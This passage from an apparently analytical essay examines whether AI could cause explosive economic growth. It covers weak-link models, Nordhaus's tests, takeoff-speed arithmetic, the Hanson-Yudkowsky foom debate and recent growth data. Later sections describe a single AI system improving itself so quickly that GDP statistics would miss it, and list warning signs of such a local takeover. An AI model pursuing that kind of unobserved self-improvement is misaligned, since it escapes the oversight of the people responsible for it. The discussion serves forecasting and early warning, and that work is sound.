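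| Tasks left to people in the end | Past pattern continues | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| None | Growth explodes, but not within 75 years | Infinite income around 2060 |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |
| 3% | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year |

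The 0.5% is the assumed rate at which people get better at their own tasks. If the past pattern continues, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. The January draft put that gain at 19%. The three endings look almost the same for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from decades of ordinary growth whether some tasks will always need people.

In the computer-industry version, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Jones's slides from May 2026 raise the 2040 figure to 13%. This version is too fast from the start, with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual rate. But it also shows that weak links need not prevent explosive growth, since income becomes infinite around 2060 and growth must pass 30% between 2040 and then.

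Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The post argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and predicts robots with the general abilities of a typical worker by about 2030. After that, energy would be a more likely limit on growth. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, think people will probably keep some jobs for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class.

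The post is right about where the disagreement lies, but its date for capable robots is a guess based on trends in mostly cognitive tests. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents did much paid work, so the historical pace of automation may be a poor guide to the next twenty years. In the interview, Jones agreed that land and natural resources could also be weak links, which automating all human work would not remove.

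### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in American economic data for signs of an approaching acceleration and concluded that it was "not near". The tests described here are from the revised version, Nordhaus (2017), which defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year. The final version, Nordhaus (2021), appeared in an economics journal.

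If people spent a growing share of their income on the products whose prices fell fastest, cost disease would work in reverse and growth would speed up. Nordhaus tested this across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 and found that shifts in spending instead slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was an exception, since its share of spending rose as its prices fell.

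The other six tests concern production. In Nordhaus's model, labour works with rapidly improving information capital, meaning computers, software and similar assets. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, information capital gradually comes to dominate production and growth rises without limit. With an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years.

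| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising share of income for capital | Up by about 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
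| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, though the share of computer equipment had recently fallen | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from computers raising productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. Nordhaus extrapolated the two positive trends and found that each would take roughly a century or more to reach that level.

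Newer data make little difference. The elasticity estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are mostly well below 1, which makes the first test more negative. In their figures for private business, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2120, somewhat later than Nordhaus's estimate of 2100. Computers' share of income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years, because their prices fell faster than their use grew. This is what cost disease predicts, and it counts against the idea that information capital is coming to dominate the economy.

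The tests can show that an acceleration has not started, but are much less able to show that one is far away. In Hansen and Prescott's model of the Industrial Revolution, output and wages show no sign of the coming change until the new method becomes profitable. Nordhaus also acknowledges that replacing the last worker differs from earlier automation. Cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none removes the need for pilots. A trend measured during the first change is little help in predicting when the second will happen.

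### Whether explosive growth needs an exact parameter value

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that models of explosive growth depend on the exact value of one parameter, the exponent on capital, which is 1 in the AK model. If the true value is slightly lower, each addition to capital raises output by less than the last, and growth eventually falls back to a rate set by technology. If it is slightly higher, output reaches infinity in finite time. Nobody can measure the exponent accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

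Erdil and Besiroglu answer that automated research widens the range of exponents for which growth keeps accelerating, to anything above 0.68. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that research would keep its present returns if machines multiplied the number of researchers, and notes that a better way to make pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. It expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before growth settles at a higher steady rate, but it struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30%.

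This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of infinite output. It matters less for the first few decades, because a value slightly below 1 slows growth only gradually. In the earlier AK example, with a 5% income share for fixed resources, growth was still 14% a year after capital had doubled ten times.

Models with weak links can be just as sensitive. In Jones and Tonetti's, when the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero, long-run growth in income per person is

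g = Φ·n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly output feeds back into further output through research and automation. If the past pattern continues, Φ is 0.95, and population growth of 1% a year gives long-run growth of 19%. At 0.90 the answer would be 9%, at 0.98 it would be 49%, and above 1 growth would explode. By their approximation, raising the pace of automation from 1.7% of remaining tasks a year to 1.8% would be enough to push Φ past 1. Yet the next few decades would look nearly the same in all these cases, because the economy moves towards its long-run rate so slowly. For those decades, the speed of automation matters much more than which side of the threshold the economy is on.

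### Work that people want other people to do

Some work may stay human even though machines could do it. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of baristas, who still have jobs although machines can already pour coffee. Baristas in Washington earned an average of $17.47 an hour in 2023, while the average wage in India was $2 to $3. They earn so much more because their customers can afford to pay a person and their employers have to compete with other well-paid jobs. As machines made people richer, human service could take a growing share of spending and hold back GDP growth.

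Binder accepts that human services would become expensive but denies that this would stop the growth of factories, power stations and robots. GDP can lag far behind physical output, so people's preference for human company is a stronger objection to forecasts of GDP than to forecasts of industrial capacity.

Foundation for American Innovation goes further, arguing that production needs consumers. Even the rich have only 24 hours a day in which to consume, and owners who spent all their income on more factories would eventually have more capacity than anyone wanted. This could well limit an economy that served only household demand. The argument would be weaker if governments kept buying machines for military or strategic reasons.

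### Regulation and competition between states

Regulation could require that humans do certain tasks, or slow the building of automated factories. Binder expects such rules to delay growth but doubts that they could prevent it, because an automated economy could operate almost anywhere and would be enormously profitable. If one American state banned robots, investors would build their factories in a neighboring state. If the United States refused the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two countries would fail unless they could stop every other country from acquiring robots and capable AI.

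The argument is stronger for factories, whose products can cross borders, than for services that people use where they live. A country that required a human doctor to approve every prescription would pay more for health care, but it would not soon lose its patients to a neighbour. Such rules could preserve weak links in medicine, law and education for a long time while industry automated quickly.

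Governments can also act faster than the argument suggests. Binder mentions that the US government placed temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. It is harder to judge whether states could keep stricter limits in place. Competition gives each state a reason to break an agreement on limits, but a state that feared losing the race would also have a reason to want one.

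## How sharp the break would be

How fast an economy grows under a new growth mode is a separate question from how long the transition takes. An economy moving toward doubling every month could reach that rate in half a year or in more than five years, depending on how the new kind of production combines with the old.

### A two-part economy

Suppose the part of the economy that people run grows by 3% a year, roughly today's world rate, while an automated part doubles every year. If both parts make the same things, total output is their sum, and total growth is a weighted average of their growth rates. When the automated part makes 1% of output, the whole economy grows by 3.7% a year. Measured once a year after that, the rate rises to 4.3%, 5.4%, 7.6%, 11%, 17% and 26%. For the first year or two, this would look like an ordinary boom.

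The formula for the length of a transition in Hanson's CES model, ln 81 / (a(h − g)), also applies here. If the automated part doubles every year, the fast rate h is 69% a year. The slow rate g is 3%, and a is 1 because total output is a plain sum of the two parts. The automated part therefore goes from 10% to 90% of output in 4.39/0.663, or 6.6 years. If it doubles every month, h is 832% a year and the same change takes about half a year.

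Simply adding the two parts assumes that neither makes the other more productive. Hanson's fitted value for the industrial transition, a = 0.094, implies strong complementarity and makes every transition nearly 11 times as long. In the complementary cases below, 10% and 90% are the weight of the automated part's growth rate in total growth, because output no longer divides neatly between the two parts.

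| Automated part doubles | Combination | From 10% to 90% | As a multiple of today's 23-year doubling time | Time for growth to rise from 5% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | Sum | 6.6 years | 0.29 | 4.7 years |
| Every month | Sum | 6 months | 0.02 | 4 months |
| Every year | Complementary | 70 years | 3.1 | 50 years |
| Every month | Complementary | 5.6 years | 0.24 | 3.4 years |

In Hanson's fit, the transition to farming took about 0.01 of the hunting economy's doubling time, and the transition to industry is taking about half of the farming economy's doubling time. By that measure, a takeover in about six years would be roughly twice as abrupt as the Industrial Revolution but far less abrupt than the arrival of farming, which only the six-month case comes close to matching.

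History is little help in choosing a, because the two past values differ by a factor of 25. With farming's value of 2.4, a monthly mode would take over in under three months. The value for digital workers might be high because they would compete with people for the same jobs, or low because they would depend for years on mines, ports and power stations that people built and still run. Bottleneck tasks could slow the change further or stop it partway.

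In the complementary monthly case, output halfway through the transition is about 1,600 times what the old economy alone would have produced. That is more than ten doublings, and probably past the point where land and heat seriously limit growth. Growth might therefore peak at a doubling time of about two months and never reach one month.

### Christiano's test

"Takeoff" usually means the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, a research group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Christiano proposed a test based on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, output should double over a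 complete eight-year interval before the first two-year interval in which it doubles, and so on.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expected a slow takeoff because people can usually make a slightly worse version of something before they make the best one, and slightly worse AI would already transform the economy. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards, since an economy that doubles in four years grows 19% a year.

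The Industrial Revolution passes the general form of the test easily. In De Long's series, world output doubled in the 50 years from 1800 to 1850, and it did not come close to doubling in a quarter of that time, 12.5 years, until a century later.

Total output also passes the test when the automated part doubles every year. The first four-year doubling of total output starts when the automated part produces about 6% of it and ends when that part produces 47%. Total output never quite doubles in one year, because the rest of the economy always grows more slowly.

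The sum with monthly doubling clearly fails, because its first four-year doubling ends almost a year after its first one-year doubling starts. The automated part makes only 0.02% of output when that one-year doubling starts.

The complementary monthly case narrowly fails, because the one-year doubling starts about three days before the four-year doubling ends. If the old economy grew by 3.5% a year instead of 3%, the same case would pass by about ten days. With the two-week doubling time that Hanson's method projects, it would fail by about nine months.

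Whether a takeoff counts as slow depends on complementarity as well as speed. For a plain sum, the dividing line is where the automated part grows 3.2-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. With Hanson's industrial value of a, it is where that part doubles about every month.

Christiano reached nearly the same line with simpler arithmetic, in a reply to the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, which argued that AI might improve steadily for years but affect GDP only when it was about to become transformative. He considered AI that substitutes perfectly for people and whose output triples every year. The economy first doubles in a single year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100% of human output, and human output grew a little, so the economy had already doubled.

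He thought AI's economic output was then growing more than threefold a year, from a base in the billions of dollars. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, but almost all of that probability was on cases close to the threshold for counting as fast. He expected complementarity to slow the takeoff. He also thought that progress would need more computers and large experiments, which extra AI workers could not supply immediately, and that investment could not keep rising at its current pace.

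AI research could have the opposite effect. If most AI systems worked on improving AI, progress could speed up once they matched millions of human workers, rather than billions. Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a slow takeoff very likely. With only tens or hundreds of billions, the likelihood of a slow takeoff would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

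### Hanson's six-year transition

In 2000, Hanson illustrated the next transition with a growth mode that doubles the economy every 2.3 weeks and complements the present economy as strongly as industry complemented farming. In his scenario, growth first rises noticeably in 2041. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had between two million BC and 2040. Under the transition formula, the change from 10% to 90% takes about three years.

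Christiano's test can be applied to Hanson's 2004 version, in which the economy grows by 8%, 14%, 50%, 150% and 500% in successive years. If growth is steady within each year, the first one-year doubling starts in late July 2044, about five months before the first four-year doubling ends in early January 2045. Hanson's transition therefore counts as fast, although he is best known in this debate for arguing against a sudden takeoff.

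### One system or the whole economy

Hanson made that argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a series of blog posts in 2008 and a live debate in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. They agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking and that this could change the world quickly, but they disagreed about whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else.

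Yudkowsky imagined a small team that finds a few deep insights, combines them with published work and builds an AI able to rewrite itself. Hanson saw less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%.

Hanson compared the idea to a company that improves a set of tools, uses them to make better tools, and sells almost nothing until it can outcompete the world. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962 he saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team later demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it did not become radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large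 community.

Hanson also thought that the advantage of going first had shrunk with each growth mode. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and the other half from their neighbours copying them. The places that industrialised first gained a smaller lead, because they needed trading partners and others could copy their methods. Hanson attributed the trend mainly to information leaking more easily.

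Yudkowsky replied that all this growth had happened while the human brain stayed essentially the same. People could reinvest the gains from farming or science in more tools and more people, but not in faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could reinvest its gains in its own intelligence, so he considered the origin of life and the evolution of human intelligence better comparisons than farming and industry.

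Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the difference using the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, so the number of neutrons kept growing. A few emerged only after a delay, and without them the reaction would have died out. The number therefore doubled only every two minutes. If each neutron had led on average to 1.0006 more without counting the delayed ones, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the corresponding question is whether a system can keep improving with the software and computers it can already get, or must wait for new chip factories.

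In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how fast the improvement would have to be. Hanson described the scenario as an AI growing by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, in roughly a week, which is one doubling every three hours. Yudkowsky thought this figure was wrong and expected the AI to need some years to reach the critical point. He said a two-year takeoff would still support his argument, as long as it stayed inside one project. Hanson answered that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it.

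Developments since then have counted against both pictures. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has advanced much faster than the brain emulation Hanson expected, and describes Christiano as the main heir to the gradualist side. Leading AI has also come from companies with enormous data centres, not small teams in basements. Those companies buy chips and electricity from the rest of the economy, as Hanson's account would suggest. But their size alone does not rule out the local scenario, because one of them could still get far ahead if its research began to speed up further research, and secrecy would help it do so.

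### How output statistics could miss a local takeoff

To calculate GDP, statisticians measure what people buy and sell, and generally value a company's in-house research at its cost. An AI that worked for a year on improving itself would add to GDP mainly through what the company spent on chips, electricity and staff. If the AI's abilities grew a thousandfold on the same hardware, measured output might hardly change until the company sold the results or used them to take control of something.

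A fast change across the whole economy could also go unnoticed at first. In the monthly case with a plain sum, the automated part adds only 0.8 percentage points to annual growth when it makes 0.1% of output, but ten months later it makes half of output. An ordinary revision to the growth figures can be larger than that early 0.8-point effect. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the first estimate of growth for July to September by 0.9 points.

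*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues against using world output to date advanced AI or judge how fast it takes off. The post argues that a definition from the researcher Ajeya Cotra is better than waiting for output to double in a year. Software meets her definition if it would speed up growth tenfold were people to use it everywhere it was profitable. The post cautions that even her definition still relies on GDP. Christiano's test remains useful for deciding whether the economy changes gradually, but it cannot rule out that a single system has pulled ahead.

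### Growth and productivity in 2025 and 2026

World growth shows no break so far. The IMF expects it to slow from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, then recover to 3.4% in 2027, according to the Associated Press. It forecasts US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027.

U.S. growth has been stronger but uneven in recent quarters. BEA puts the annual rate at 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. It was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*).

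Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better indicator of whether AI is helping people produce more. The table shows the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for US businesses outside farming, from *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Productivity growth, annual rate |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
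| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

Productivity had its fastest growth since 2020 in the latest quarter, as output rose while hours worked stayed the same. But quarterly figures are volatile, and over the past year productivity grew only slightly faster than its average since 1947. Growth is stronger than in the weak years before the pandemic, but it picked up before AI agents did much paid work. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year, so there is no sign yet that machines are transforming physical production.

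Labour's share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most models of machine workers predict a falling share, but the fall could have other causes. Profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by nearly 19% over the year, which could also have many causes besides automation.

The clearest effect of AI is on investment. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that in the first estimate for the third quarter, spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and software spending at 9.6%. Imports of chips and other AI equipment also surged, so part of the computer spending adds nothing to American output. Data centres also displaced home building, and residential investment fell at a rate of 3.3%. AI's net contribution to growth is therefore smaller than the investment figures suggest,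 and neither agency's release estimates it. An economist at the bank BNP Paribas said AI supports growth but is not its only cause.

Building data centres raises GDP immediately, whether or not the finished machines replace any workers. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that economists and policymakers expect the spending to produce significant productivity gains. Those gains would add to slow global productivity growth, which fell from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to about 0.8% in the 2020s, according to World Bank data cited in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

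### What economists and forecasters expect

Most economists expect AI to help growth but not to transform it soon. 冷眸 reports that the Financial Times asked 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe about the next ten years, and 54% expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly in growth and productivity from AI. This percentage does not measure how large the gains would be.

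Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists surveyed by the Financial Times and the Booth business school expect US growth to continue. Their most common answer for when the next recession would start was 2029 or later, and they considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause. These economists see AI mainly as a source of demand that could disappear.

People at AI companies often forecast much more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on growth of 10–15% a year, and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, has advised people to prepare for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.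 They note that Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes such gaps mostly to different assumptions about AI. People who forecast high growth assume AI will be able to do almost any intellectual task, while most economists assume it will improve gradually and often consider only existing models. That explanation doesn't fit Moll and Imas, who expect an explosion in AI's abilities but still doubt that growth will follow quickly.

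In the two-part economy, if the automated part doubles every year and simply adds to the rest, total growth stays between 4% and 5% for only about a year before rising further. With Hanson's industrial value of a, it stays in that range for about 11 years. Moll and Imas's baseline would therefore require strong complementarity, slow adoption or an automated sector that stops doubling every year.

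Forecasters disagree less about the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about 80% of each group it surveyed expected the world to change little by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by that date under conditions resembling a singularity.

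A public bet gives a more precise forecast. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a wager on whether real US output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak in any one year through 2033. Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a 20% chance. If the automated part of the economy doubled every year and added to the rest, growth would reach 15% about five years after that part reached 1% of output. For growth to reach 15% by the 2033 deadline, the automated part would have to reach 1% by around the end of 2028. The economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

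### Early signs of each path

If the automated part of the economy took several years to take over, the change should appear in that part's growth before it appears in total growth. Sales of work done by AI would keep doubling, and productivity would rise in the industries that bought it. If the change reached physical production, orders for robots and machinery would grow too, and manufacturing productivity would start growing again. World growth would then pass 5% and keep climbing. A boom in data-centre construction alone would fade when companies stopped increasing their spending, and it would do little to raise productivity permanently.

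If total output were simply the sum of the existing economy and an automated part that doubled every month, official statistics would leave little time to react. Growth could go from 5% to 30% in four months, and the first US estimate for a quarter arrives about a month after the quarter ends. Weekly or monthly data on electricity use, machinery output and the price of automated work would give earlier warning. Even with those data, the automated part could grow from too small to notice to half of all output in less than a year.

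Signs that one system was pulling ahead would appear inside AI companies. The most informative would be research speeding up without a matching rise in staff or computing power, together with a company reserving a growing share of chips for its own use. Another would be a widening gap between a company's internal models and the ones it sells. Outsiders can see little of this unless companies let them, and Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence unpublished.
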